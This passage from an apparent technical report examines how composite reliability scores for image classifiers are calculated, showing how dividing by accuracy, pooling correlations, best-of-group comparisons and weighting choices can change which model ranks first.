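| Restyled images, accuracy | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Corrupted images, ratio | 0.62 | 0.60 |
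| Corrupted images, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.44 |

On restyled images, the vision-language models' higher ratio comes mostly from higher accuracy on those images. They classify about 29 more images in every hundred correctly than the standard models do. Dividing their restyled accuracy of 0.74 by the standard models' in-distribution accuracy of 0.81, instead of by their own, lowers their ratio from 1.00 to 0.91. About four-fifths of the gain in the ratio remains, and the other fifth comes from their lower in-distribution accuracy.

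On corrupted images, the two groups have similar ratios, 0.60 and 0.62, even though the vision-language models classify about six fewer images per hundred correctly than the other group.

Vision-language models take 14 of the top 15 places in Hesse and colleagues' ranking of accuracy on restyled images before division. The best vision-language model scores 0.87, and the best other model scores 0.79. This gap is much smaller than the average gap, partly because the other model also learned from a very large collection of images.

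Some vision-language models have ratios above 1, such as CLIP-L/14 with 1.04, even though sketches are probably not easier to recognise than photos. One likely reason is that some of the restyled test sets have far fewer classes than the 1,000 in ordinary ImageNet, which makes a correct answer easier. The change of style may therefore have made recognition harder even for a model with a ratio of 1.

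Feuer and colleagues add a minimum accuracy because a model can have a high ratio while classifying few images correctly. They call a model robust if it is at least 75% accurate on ordinary images and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under a shift. The minimum excludes, for example, a small vision-language model that is only 36% accurate on ordinary images and keeps 72% of that accuracy under a shift, which leaves it about 26% accurate. ResNet-34 keeps only 42% of its accuracy but still classifies more of the shifted images correctly, about 31%.

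The minimum doesn't solve the problem among accurate models, though:

| | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP-ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 88.3% | 75.5% |
| Average ratio under natural shifts | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Estimated shifted accuracy | 71.3% | 70.9% |
| Robust by the definition | no | yes |

CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 do about equally well on shifted images, and EfficientNet-L2 is far better on ordinary ones, yet only CLIP counts as robust. The HR score, which adds accuracy and ratio, is 1.694 for CLIP and 1.690 for EfficientNet-L2. On these figures, a user with both kinds of images would have little reason to choose CLIP.

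### Correlations that come from the division itself

Researchers also use property scores to study whether robustness and accuracy go together, and here a shared denominator can produce a relationship that isn't in the data. Take four models in which shifted accuracy has nothing to do with in-distribution accuracy:

| In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.714 |
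| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.857 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.667 |

The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and shifted accuracy is exactly zero. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and the ratio is −0.81, because dividing the same shifted accuracy by a higher in-distribution accuracy gives a smaller ratio. Someone who saw only the property scores might conclude that accurate models are fragile.

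The division can also create positive correlations. Suppose each of the four models comes in two versions, one with an accuracy under attack of 0.20 and the other 0.30, again unrelated to the other accuracies. The shift ratio and the attack ratio then have a correlation of about 0.4, because a low in-distribution accuracy raises both.

In real data, this effect combines with any relationship between the accuracies themselves. The undivided accuracies could therefore be positively correlated even when the correlation between accuracy and a robustness ratio is near zero. Hesse and colleagues found positive correlations even though the division lowers them, so the relationships between the undivided accuracies are probably stronger.

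*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, tests whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset also does well on another. Instead of dividing by the in-distribution result, it fits a line that predicts each unfamiliar result from the in-distribution one, then correlates the residuals. These residuals are close to effective robustness. In the example with four models, they would have no correlation with in-distribution accuracy, as intended. The method assumes a roughly linear relationship, so a tester should look at the plot first.

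### Average shift or worst shift?

A tester with several shifts also has to combine them, and this choice interacts with the division. In the earlier example, Model A leads on the average shift but falls behind on the worst one, the third hospital. A plain average gives that hospital a weight of one-third, and using the worst shift gives it all the weight. Weights in between show where the order flips:

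| Weight of the third hospital | Accuracy, Model A | Accuracy, Model B | Ratio, Model A | Ratio, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third (plain average) | 0.840 | 0.780 | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| One-half | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 0.856 |
| Three-quarters | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.839 |
| All (worst shift) | 0.680 | 0.740 | 0.708 | 0.822 |

Model B has the higher ratio when the third hospital gets more than 38% of the weight, but it has the higher accuracy only when that weight exceeds 67%. If half the shifted scans come from the third hospital, Model B therefore has the higher ratio even though Model A classifies more of the scans correctly. Hesse and colleagues combine their restyled datasets with a geometric mean, which gives both models a ratio of 0.866 when applied to the three shifts here.

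Accuracy under the worst shift is also more sensitive to chance than the average. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80 under every shift and the tester uses 128 scans for each. The average will be about 0.80, but the lowest of three results will typically be about 0.77, and the lowest of ten about 0.75. A model tested under more shifts therefore tends to get a lower worst-case score even if it is no less robust. With 1,024 scans for each shift, the lowest of three would be about 0.79.

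A hospital that knows where its scans will come from can weight each shift by the number of scans it expects and compare the undivided accuracies. This gives the expected share of correct answers, but a model chosen this way can still serve one group of patients badly. If the third hospital has to choose one model for its own patients, Model B would make fewer errors (260 in 1,000 scans) than Model A (320), even though Model A does better elsewhere.

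## Which properties improve together, and which training methods raise the score?

If the five properties always rose and fell together, the hospital could measure only the easiest one. Otherwise, it has to measure all five, and a training method that improves one may not improve the others. The two largest studies seem to disagree about whether the properties move together. In 2023, Corso and colleagues found little connection between most properties in their 521 models, while Hesse and colleagues found that most properties improve together in their 326.

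### Correlations among models trained in similar ways

Corso and colleagues sorted their models into seven groups by training method. For each property, they subtracted the group's average from each model's score, then pooled the groups and calculated the correlations between properties. This removes any correlation that exists only because one method is better than another at several properties.

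The subtraction can change the answer completely. Suppose there are four models trained from scratch and four fine-tuned models, meaning that they started from a network already trained on other images:

| Group | Distribution-shift robustness | Calibration | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.80 or 0.84 | 0.70 or 0.74 | one for each combination |
| Fine-tuned | 0.90 or 0.94 | 0.84 or 0.88 | one for each combination |

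Across all eight models, the correlation between robustness and calibration is 0.89. After subtracting the group averages, it is zero. Switching from the first method to the second improves both properties, but you can't use robustness to predict calibration when choosing among the four fine-tuned models.

With the averages subtracted, most pairs of properties had an R² below 0.2. There were a few exceptions:

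- Distribution-shift robustness and calibration rose together on all three tasks.
- In-distribution accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative correlation, which dividing by accuracy would tend to produce anyway.
- On the satellite images, OOD detection was correlated with several other properties.
- On the lymph-node slides, accuracy was correlated with calibration.

The first exception follows partly from the formulas, because both property scores use the same three shifted test sets. The correlation was also strongest among the fine-tuned models, a group that mixes different network designs, sizes and kinds of pre-training. Subtracting one average for the whole group leaves those differences in place, so the correlation may be the kind the subtraction was meant to remove.

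Two properties with an R² below 0.2 can still have a correlation of up to 0.45. Measurement error also lowers the observed R². Suppose the true accuracies under attack of the models in a group average about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and each model is tested on its own random draw of 128 images. Chance then adds slightly more variation than the real differences between models do. A true correlation of 0.6 with another, perfectly measured property would show up as an R² of about 0.17.

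### Underspecification

Corso and colleagues interpret the low correlations as a sign of underspecification, a problem D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020. A large network has so many adjustable values that many settings of them fit the training task equally well. Training picks one of these settings more or less by chance, and the settings can differ widely on anything the training task doesn't test.

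If the hospital trained Model A ten times from different random starting points, all ten might get about 96% of familiar scans right but differ under attack. Choosing the most accurate version would then be close to choosing at random for adversarial robustness. It is therefore better to measure every property that matters before choosing a version.

If the properties are independent, developers could improve each one with a separate method and combine the methods. Corso and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it systematically, and low correlations among finished models don't show that the methods will combine well. On the wildlife photos, adversarial training always reduced accuracy and robustness to distribution shift.

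### What each training method did to the HR score

| Method | What the developer does | Main effect | Gain in the best HR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | combines the outputs of up to five models | improves almost everything except OOD detection | about 0.12 |
| Data augmentation | trains on randomly altered images | improves most properties, calibration most of all | about 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | starts from a network trained on other images | improves distribution-shift robustness, calibration and OOD detection | about 0.08 |
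| Adversarial training | trains on attacked images | raises adversarial robustness, often lowers accuracy slightly | some |
| Unlabelled data | adds images without labels | modest gains that vary by task | some |
| Subgroup-aware training | uses information such as which camera took the photo | little consistent effect | none |

The gains are averages over the three tasks. A gain of 0.12 is large because it means the five property scores rise by a total of 0.60. Subgroup-aware training is the clearest disappointment because it is meant to improve distribution-shift robustness but did not do so consistently.

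Fine-tuning had a smaller effect on the lymph-node slides than on the other tasks because the fine-tuned models were much easier to attack than the baselines. Corso and colleagues suspect the large size of the pre-trained networks made them more vulnerable. Adversarial training made little difference on the slides, where the models already resisted attacks fairly well. This resistance may be due to the task having only two classes, which gives an attacker fewer wrong answers to aim for.

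Adversarial training was the only method that consistently produced high adversarial robustness, and in the HR score that gain can outweigh a good deal of lost accuracy. Suppose it raised Model A's accuracy under attack from 0.10 to 0.40 but lowered its in-distribution accuracy from 0.96 to 0.93 and its shifted accuracy from 0.84 to 0.81. The HR score would rise from 0.744 to 0.802. However, attacking every training image ten times made training take about ten times as long.

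Temperature scaling is applied after a model has been trained. The developer divides all the logits, the raw class scores, by one number, the temperature, chosen to make the confidences fit a set of familiar images. In the earlier example with logits of 10, 8 and 8, a temperature of 2 lowers the highest probability from 0.79 to 0.58. The same class still has the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change. Corso and colleagues found that the method usually improved calibration and had no strong effect on anything else. An already well-calibrated model has little to gain from it. Even perfect calibration would add only 0.024 to Model A's HR score.

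### How much of the gain comes from the comparison itself?

Corso and colleagues calculated each gain by comparing the best model in a group with the best baseline model. They had a reason for this: some of their randomly chosen training settings turned out badly, so an average would have been unfair to the method. But the best of many models tends to beat the best of a few, even if the method does nothing. If HR scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best model is typically this far above the average:

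| Models in the group | Best model's lead over the average |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.075 |

A group of 100 models would therefore seem to beat a baseline group of 10 by about 0.03. Groups with more varied settings also have an advantage, because when scores are more spread out, the best model is further above the average. The public baseline models had tuned settings and differed mainly in their random starting points, so their scores probably varied less. Part of the lead may also be luck on the test images, especially in the attack test, which used 128.

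The ensembles had further advantages. For each result, Corso and colleagues built 50 random ensembles of the same size and kept the one that did best on a set of familiar validation images. They also fitted a weight for each model's logits. With only one model, this is the same as temperature scaling, so even an "ensemble" of one was better calibrated than an ordinary model. They drew the ensembles from the public models, some of which had learned from unlabelled data or altered images, so an ensemble could include better models than the plain baselines.

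It is fairer to judge ensembling by comparing ensembles of several models with one-model ensembles, which had the same selection and scaling. On the lymph-node task, most of the improvement seems to have come from selecting a good model, and ensembles of five models did worse than smaller ones. On the satellite images, most properties kept improving as the number of models grew. Ensembling itself probably helps, but by less than 0.12 on average.

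The gain from data augmentation is harder to interpret because two accounts of the same research differ. The paper reports that the best models trained on altered images improved most in calibration, on all three tasks. CSET's summary reports no clear improvement in calibration or OOD detection from augmentation. Both could be true if the summary describes all the models trained on altered images, not just the best ones.

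Label smoothing is another possible cause. It trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident, which can itself improve calibration. The amount of smoothing was one of the random settings for these models, so the best augmented models may have been the ones that got a helpful amount. Separating the two effects would require training models with and without augmentation, using the same smoothing for both.

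CSET calls pre-training the most promising approach, although ensembles had the larger average gain in the paper. Preferring pre-training is still reasonable for a hospital, given the doubts about the ensemble figure and the extra computing needed to run several models on every scan.

### Correlations across a whole collection

Hesse and colleagues calculated rank correlations over all 326 ImageNet models in their study, without subtracting group averages. Most of the nine measurements rose together. Accuracy correlated strongly with class balance, so the more accurate models also had smaller differences between their best and worst classes. Object focus, the tendency to ignore the background, correlated strongly with every other measurement except calibration.

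Accuracy and adversarial robustness were positively correlated, contrary to the common expectation that improving one worsens the other. Calibration error correlated with few of the other properties. The main discussion lists significant correlations only with robustness to restyled images, class balance and shape bias, though an appendix also reports a significant negative correlation with accuracy.

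The paper and the 2023 study disagree less than their wording suggests, because they describe correlations of similar size differently. The rank correlations between accuracy and the three kinds of robustness are 0.62, 0.44 and 0.35. Their squares are about 0.38, 0.19 and 0.12, so two of the three would fall below the R² of 0.2 that Corso and colleagues treat as weak.

### Matched comparisons of training methods

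Hesse and colleagues also compared matched sets of models that differ mainly in training method. Using the average of each set avoids the best-against-best problem. The larger training collection in the table is ImageNet-21k, and the baseline is ImageNet-1k. Transformers are networks that relate all parts of an image to each other. In self-supervised pre-training, a network first learns from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in hidden patches, and the developer then fine-tunes the whole network on labelled images.

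| Average | Larger training collection (16 pairs of transformers) | Adversarial training (11 pairs) | Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning (25 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Restyled images | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
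| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Class balance | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Object focus | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| Shape bias | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| Estimated change in QUBA score | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The last row is calculated from these rounded averages using the published QUBA constants, so it could be off by 0.1 or more. By the same calculation, the larger training collection raises the score by about 0.4 for convolutional networks, an older design that scans the image with small filters.

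A developer who followed the HR score would probably adopt adversarial training, but one who followed the QUBA score would have little reason to. In the HR score, the method's gain of 0.40 in adversarial robustness would add 0.08, while its loss of 0.08 in accuracy would subtract only 0.016. In the QUBA score, the same loss of accuracy subtracts 0.44 points and the gain in robustness adds 0.20. Adversarial training leaves the QUBA score roughly unchanged only because the models also rely much more on shape, which adds another 0.45.

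Pre-training helps only if the fine-tuning is thorough. When developers left the self-supervised network unchanged and trained only a final layer, accuracy averaged 0.75, compared with 0.81 for ordinary models, and adversarial robustness was 0.10, compared with 0.20. The estimated QUBA score drops by about 0.7. Corso and colleagues took an intermediate approach, retraining one to eight layers of each pre-trained network. Self-supervised networks also usually learn from more images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data.

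Several of the differences could be due to chance. Hesse and colleagues mark a difference with one star if its p-value is below 0.2, which would happen in about a fifth of comparisons even if the methods had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the larger collection significantly improves only accuracy and calibration for transformers, and only calibration for convolutional networks. The evidence for self-supervised pre-training with fine-tuning is stronger, with five improvements significant at 0.05.

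### A stronger attack removes some of the gains

Two of these five improvements concern robustness, and the one in adversarial robustness depends on the attack. The main results use two fairly simple attacks, and several of the gains look different in the AutoAttack results that Hesse and colleagues also report:

| Adversarial robustness | Two simpler attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
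| Long training (600 passes through the data) | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Training with labelled and unlabelled images | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |

An ordinary model trained for a long time seems almost as robust as an adversarially trained one under the simpler attacks, but it is barely better than the standard model under AutoAttack. The simpler attacks can fail when a model's gradients are misleading, and long training may have produced such gradients. Adversarially trained models did better under AutoAttack than under the simpler attacks, which suggests that AutoAttack was limited to smaller changes to the image.

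Hesse and colleagues conclude that the choice of attack hardly affects their findings. This is true of the direction of most differences, but their size matters more to a developer. Their results with AutoAttack agree with Corso and colleagues' finding that only adversarial training makes a model much harder to attack.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

| | Corso and colleagues | Hesse and colleagues |
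|---|---|---|
| Tasks | wildlife photos, satellite images, lymph-node slides | ImageNet |
| Correlations | within groups of similarly trained models | across the whole collection |
| Main attack test | AutoAttack, up to 3 brightness steps | two simpler attacks, 8-step setting |
| Calibration | familiar and shifted images | familiar images only |
| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | weak negative correlation | positive correlation |

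The most important difference is probably how the correlations are calculated. The ImageNet collection covers more than a decade of networks, and better data and designs improve many properties at once. Comparing models within a group removes much of the effect of that shared progress. The hospital needs the within-group result to choose among versions of Model A, and the whole-collection result to choose among public models of different ages and designs.

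The attack used to test robustness can't explain the opposite signs in the last row, because the correlation stayed positive when Hesse and colleagues used AutoAttack. This correlation mostly describes ordinary models, which make up most of the collection and differ only slightly in robustness under AutoAttack. The few adversarially trained models follow the opposite pattern, with much higher robustness and lower accuracy, so the positive correlation doesn't mean that adversarial training preserves accuracy.

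Correlations can also change with the mix of models. Adversarial robustness correlated negatively with robustness to corrupted and restyled images among convolutional networks, but positively among transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

The long-training recipe may explain much of this. Hesse and colleagues included three versions of it for 19 networks, which accounts for up to 57 of the 326 models. Most of these are probably convolutional. The three versions scored high under the simpler attacks but only 0.04 to 0.06 on corrupted images, where the standard models scored 0.50. Hesse and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but the drop is so large that a technical fault is also worth ruling out.

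Hesse and colleagues also checked whether the choice of models explains their conflicts with earlier research. One earlier study had found that adversarial robustness rises with robustness to corruption and to restyled images. With a similar selection of models, they found the same pattern, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.69, but neither correlation was significant in the full collection. Adversarial training also improved calibration in three older networks, cutting the average ECE from 0.27 to 0.09, but made it slightly worse across the 11 pairs in their main comparison. A correlation between two properties therefore depends on which models are compared, and it may not hold for the hospital's own models.

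### Does a reliability measure just track general capability?

If a property rises with accuracy anyway, a developer can report a gain in reliability just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Safetywashing*, mainly in language models. They combined 12 tests of general ability into one capability score, using the weighted combination on which the models differ most, and calculated its rank correlation with various safety tests. Many of the correlations were high, including 0.79 for a test of how well chat models satisfy human preferences.

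Ren and colleagues measured the capability of image classifiers by their ImageNet accuracy. They examined calibration in 44 standard models and adversarial robustness in a separate set of 63 adversarially trained ones. Keeping the sets apart makes sense because adversarial training lowers accuracy and raises robustness, so mixing the two kinds of model could hide a positive relationship between accuracy and robustness within each kind.

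In a study of language models, correlations below 0.40 were classed as low, and capability tests for chat models had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. By that standard, the QUBA correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and robustness to restyled images is low, and the correlation of 0.44 between accuracy and robustness to attacks is just above the cutoff. The correlation for corrupted images, 0.62, is almost as high as the average between capability tests. The comparison is rough because the standard comes from language models rather than image classifiers.

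A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important. The hospital needs a classifier that works on blurred scans, whether that ability comes from a special method or from general progress. But a researcher who claims that a method improves robustness should compare models of similar accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety test correlates with capability, and add that a low correlation doesn't by itself make a test good.

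Research on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, also finds that reliability doesn't simply follow general progress. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that overall reliability improved only modestly over 18 months of model releases. According to Princeton University's summary of its key findings, calibration improved noticeably in recent leading models, but agents' ability to tell which tasks they would solve did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

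Calibration is easy to confuse with the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence. The earlier model that is right half the time and always 50% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The HR score doesn't separately measure this second ability. Its AUROC concerns foreign scans, so it doesn't show whether Model A is less confident on the 40 in every 1,000 familiar scans that it gets wrong.

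## How far do equal weights decide which model ranks first?

Model B's lead of 0.026 on the HR score comes entirely from the attack test. All five property scores have a weight of 0.2, but the two models differ far more on some properties than on others:

| Property score | Model A's lead | Effect on the HR gap | Share of all the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | +0.060 | +0.012 | 11% |
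| Distribution-shift robustness | +0.008 | +0.002 | 2% |
| Adversarial robustness | −0.340 | −0.068 | 62% |
| Calibration | +0.040 | +0.008 | 7% |
| OOD detection | +0.100 | +0.020 | 18% |

The 0.2 in the formula is the nominal weight. The effective weight is a measurement's influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much the models differ on that measurement. Calibration and adversarial robustness have the same nominal weight, but adversarial robustness changes the gap between these two models 8.5 times as much.

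The hospital could instead scale the scores so that a lead on any property counts the same, however large it is. Model A would then rank first because it leads on four of the five properties. "Equal weights" can therefore mean equal numbers in the formula or equal influence on the result, and a different one of these two models ranks first under each meaning.

### Spread and influence among many models

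When there are many models, the standard deviation of a property score determines its influence. Suppose the hospital tests a large group of models whose five property scores are unrelated to each other and have these standard deviations:

| Property score | Standard deviation | Nominal weight | Share of the variation in the HR score | Weight needed for equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.02 | 20% | 1.5% | 28% |
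| Distribution-shift robustness | 0.02 | 20% | 1.5% | 28% |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 20% | 86% | 4% |
| Calibration | 0.02 | 20% | 1.5% | 28% |
| OOD detection | 0.05 | 20% | 10% | 11% |

Each share is the square of a property's standard deviation divided by the sum of all the squares. Ranking models by this HR score would mostly rank them by resistance to attack. The weights in the last column would give every property the same influence, as standardizing does.

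It can be reasonable for one measurement to influence the ranking more than the others. If some models keep half their correct answers under attack and others keep almost none, the hospital may well want that to count for more than a difference of 0.02 in calibration. Making every measurement equally influential would require giving the highest weights to the measurements on which the models differ least, and those differences may be mostly chance.

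### Measurements that overlap

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which also works when the measurements are correlated. They call it the main effect. It is the share of the variation in the composite that you could predict from one measurement alone. If the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the measurement and the composite.

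Correlation between measurements can change their main effects a great deal. If a composite averages five standardized, unrelated measurements with equal weights, each has a main effect of 0.20. If two of them instead have a correlation of 0.8, those two each have a main effect of 0.49 and the other three have 0.15 each, although someone reading the formula would still think that all five count equally. These main effects add up to more than 1 because the two correlated measurements predict much of the same variation.

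Paruolo and colleagues applied this to six published composites, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. In many cases, an indicator's declared importance was very different from its main effect. Often, no set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 could fix this. In the extreme case where accuracy and shifted accuracy were perfectly correlated, both would always have the same correlation with the total, so no choice of weights could make one more influential than the other.

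The QUBA score has a mild form of this problem. It groups measurements more by name than by how they correlate. Hesse and colleagues gave the three kinds of robustness a third of a weight each so that they wouldn't overshadow the rest. Sharing a weight suits measures of much the same thing, but across the 326 models adversarial robustness has no significant correlation with the other two. Accuracy and class balance are strongly correlated, yet each gets a full weight.

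The overlap is easier to see in the cervical-cell study. Albzour and Lam min-max scaled eight measurements across their nine networks and gave each a weight of 1/8. They chose equal weights to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability and to keep subjective preferences out of the score. But they class three of the measurements as classification and five as reliability, so reliability gets 62.5% of the nominal weight.

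Two of the classification measurements, accuracy and macro-F1, also agree to three decimals for eight of the nine networks, as one would expect when the five cell types are about equally common. Accuracy therefore has, in effect, a weight of 1/4.

The Brier score, which Albzour and Lam count under reliability, also overlaps with accuracy. It is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it gets worse when a model is wrong and when its confidence is too high or too low. In their published results, its correlation with accuracy is about −0.99, even without the weakest network. All nine networks were well calibrated after temperature scaling, so the differences in their Brier scores mostly reflected differences in accuracy. Three of the eight measurements therefore rank the networks in almost the same order.

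The composite counts almost the same number twice by including both accuracy and macro-F1, and this changes the ranking in one place. ViT-Tiny is third with a score of 0.787, just ahead of DenseNet121 with 0.781. When Albzour and Lam left out either accuracy or macro-F1 and kept the other, the two networks swapped places.

### At what weight does the order change?

A hospital that isn't sure how much weight adversarial robustness deserves can calculate the weight at which the two models tie. Call that weight *w* and divide the rest equally among the other four properties, so that each gets (1 − *w*) ÷ 4. Model A's four leads add up to 0.208, and Model B's one lead is 0.340. Model B is ahead when

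0.340 × *w* > 0.208 × (1 − *w*) ÷ 4

which holds for any *w* above 0.133. The equal weight of 0.2 is comfortably higher. To prefer Model A, the hospital would have to cut the weight of adversarial robustness by a third.

On the stretched accuracy scale that Corso and colleagues used for the lymph-node task, Model A's lead on accuracy grows from 0.060 to 0.200, and the weight at which the two models tie moves to 0.204. The equal weight of 0.2 is now just below that, so Model A ranks first. Anyone who defends 0.2 as neutral would also have to defend the accuracy scale, because the scale determines whether 0.2 is above or below the tying weight.

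### What published tests of the weights show

Hesse and colleagues doubled the weight of one property, or one group of properties, at a time. EVA02-B/14 ranks first in five of the weightings they show. The top five models stay much the same when the extra weight goes to accuracy, robustness, calibration or the two shortcut measurements, but Hiera models move to the top when it goes to class balance.

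A small increase in the weight of class balance changes which model ranks first. In the default ranking, Hiera-B-Plus is second with 1.03 points, behind EVA02-B/14 with 1.08. With the rounded constants, Hiera-B-Plus's class balance of 0.93 is about 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.5 for EVA02-B/14. That measurement alone gives it about 1.25 points, more than its total score. Raising the weight of class balance from 1 to about 1.06 would bring the two models level. A test that compares only single and double weights would show that the order changes, but not how small an increase is enough.

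Based on the same figures, the first-ranked model would probably change if the number of parameters counted double. EfficientNet-B6, which is half the size of EVA02-B/14, would then score about 0.85 and EVA02-B/14 about 0.82.

Albzour and Lam tested far more weightings. They drew 5,000 sets of random weights, with every possible combination equally likely, and ranked the networks again each time:

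| Result with equal weights | Share of random weightings that give the same result |
|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny is the best single network | 93.7% |
| Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M are the top two | 96.8% |
| The same networks are the top three | 45.0% |
| The same networks are the top four | 66.6% |

The top four is more stable than the top three because ViT-Tiny and DenseNet121 often trade third and fourth place. Leaving out any one of the eight measurements never changed the top two.

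This is good evidence that the choice of the pair doesn't depend on the weights, but it isn't surprising, because Swin-Tiny is best or tied for best on seven of the eight measurements in the published results. Only a weighting that strongly favours the eighth, calibration in the worst class, could move it far down the ranking. Neither of the hospital's two models leads the other so clearly.

Random weights also don't remove the double counting. Accuracy and macro-F1 still get a quarter of the weight between them on average, because each draw treats them as separate measurements. Changing the weights can't reveal faults in the measurements themselves, either. Albzour and Lam point out that cells cut from the same original photo could appear in both the training and test images, and that they didn't keep the data for temperature scaling fully separate from the test data. Both problems could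 inflate the results, whatever the weights.

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) rank ten language models by a composite score that gives equal weight to calibration, robustness to changed questions, and how well a model's uncertainty separates its wrong answers from its right ones. They tried only two other weightings, one with half the weight on calibration and one with half on robustness, and report that the top three and bottom three models kept their order.

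The published component scores make this claim look less certain. With equal weights, Qwen3-235B ranks second with 0.76 and DeepSeek R1 third with 0.75. With half the weight on calibration, the rounded components give Qwen3-235B 0.780 and DeepSeek R1 0.783, which reverses their order. This difference is within rounding error, so the unrounded scores may still support the claim, but the two models are close to a tie.

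### The case for equal weights

Equal weights have a practical advantage when nobody agrees on the right ones, because any other set invites the suspicion that the author chose it to favour a particular model or method. In *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators*, Sharpe and Andrews (2012) describe such a case. Critics said the weights in the Index of Economic Well-Being, which combines consumption, wealth, equality and economic security, were biased against sustainability, and the index switched to equal weights in its final step. They add that every weighting scheme has advantages and shortcomings.

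Readers can also check an equally weighted score in their heads. In the ranking by Salla and colleagues, Falcon-7B has component scores of 0.00, 0.51 and 0.41. Their average is 0.31, but the table gives a composite of 0.52. The composites of the two models above it are also higher than the averages of their components. Either the components or the composites must contain an error, which hardly anyone would have noticed with complicated weights.

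Equal weights are still a choice, because they depend on how the properties are divided into scores. If the hospital split distribution-shift robustness into three scores, one for each shift, and kept equal weights, each of the seven scores would get a weight of 1/7. Distribution-shift robustness would then rise from 20% to 43% of the total weight, and adversarial robustness would fall from 20% to 14%.

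### Weights that come from the use

Asking experts is one way to find the application-specific weights that Corso and colleagues recommend. When the OECD builds composite indexes, it follows the steps in its 2008 handbook and has its expert groups advise on both the variables and the weights.

Asking experts how important each property is may not give usable weights, however, because weights determine how large a gain in one measurement offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.01 in the AUROC offsets a loss of 0.01 in the attack ratio. A doctor who says that detecting foreign scans and resisting attacks are "equally important" has probably not considered whether that gain matters as much as that loss.

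It may be easier to start from what happens in use. Suppose the hospital only wants as many correct answers as possible on its own scans, and somebody tampers with a share *q* of them. The two models' shares of correct answers are:

Model A: 0.96 × (1 − *q*) + 0.10 × *q*

Model B: 0.90 × (1 − *q*) + 0.40 × *q*

Model B gives more correct answers only if *q* is above 1/6, which would mean tampering with more than one scan in six, an extraordinary rate for a hospital. But a wrong answer on a tampered scan may do more harm than one on an untampered scan, since an attacker presumably wants a particular patient to get the wrong diagnosis. If attackers tamper with one scan in 1,000, Model B is the better choice when a wrong answer on a tampered scan does more than 200 times as much harm as one on an untampered scan.

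Hospital staff can debate whether the figures of one in 1,000 and 200 times are right, which is difficult to do with a weight of 0.133. However, the calculation treats the rate of tampering as fixed, while attackers would be more likely to try if they knew the model was easy to fool. It also leaves out calibration and OOD detection, whose value depends on what the doctors do with the confidence figures and the flags.

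Albzour and Lam acknowledge that although their random weightings cover every combination, they didn't work out which combinations would suit particular clinical priorities. They suggest getting weights from clinicians in future work.

### Strong scores that make up for a weak one

Model A keeps only about one correct answer in ten under attack and still gets an HR score of 0.744. If its accuracy under attack fell to zero, its HR score would drop by 0.021, and raising any other property score by 0.104 would offset the loss.

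A geometric mean makes this harder. The tester multiplies the five property scores and takes the fifth root:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.744 | 0.770 |
| Geometric mean | 0.586 | 0.747 |
| Geometric mean, stretched accuracy | 0.574 | 0.704 |

Model B is now well ahead on both accuracy scales. A geometric mean depends on percentage changes, so the relative effect of equal losses in two properties depends on how well the model already scores on each. A small loss in the attack ratio lowers the composite score nearly nine times as much as the same loss in the AUROC for Model A, and just under twice as much for Model B.

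The geometric mean therefore also changes the effective weights. Model B's attack ratio is 4.3 times Model A's, while Model A's largest lead, on OOD detection, is a factor of 1.125. With the other four weights equal, Model B ranks first whenever adversarial robustness has more than 4% of the weight, so choosing the geometric mean nearly decides the ranking before the weights are set.

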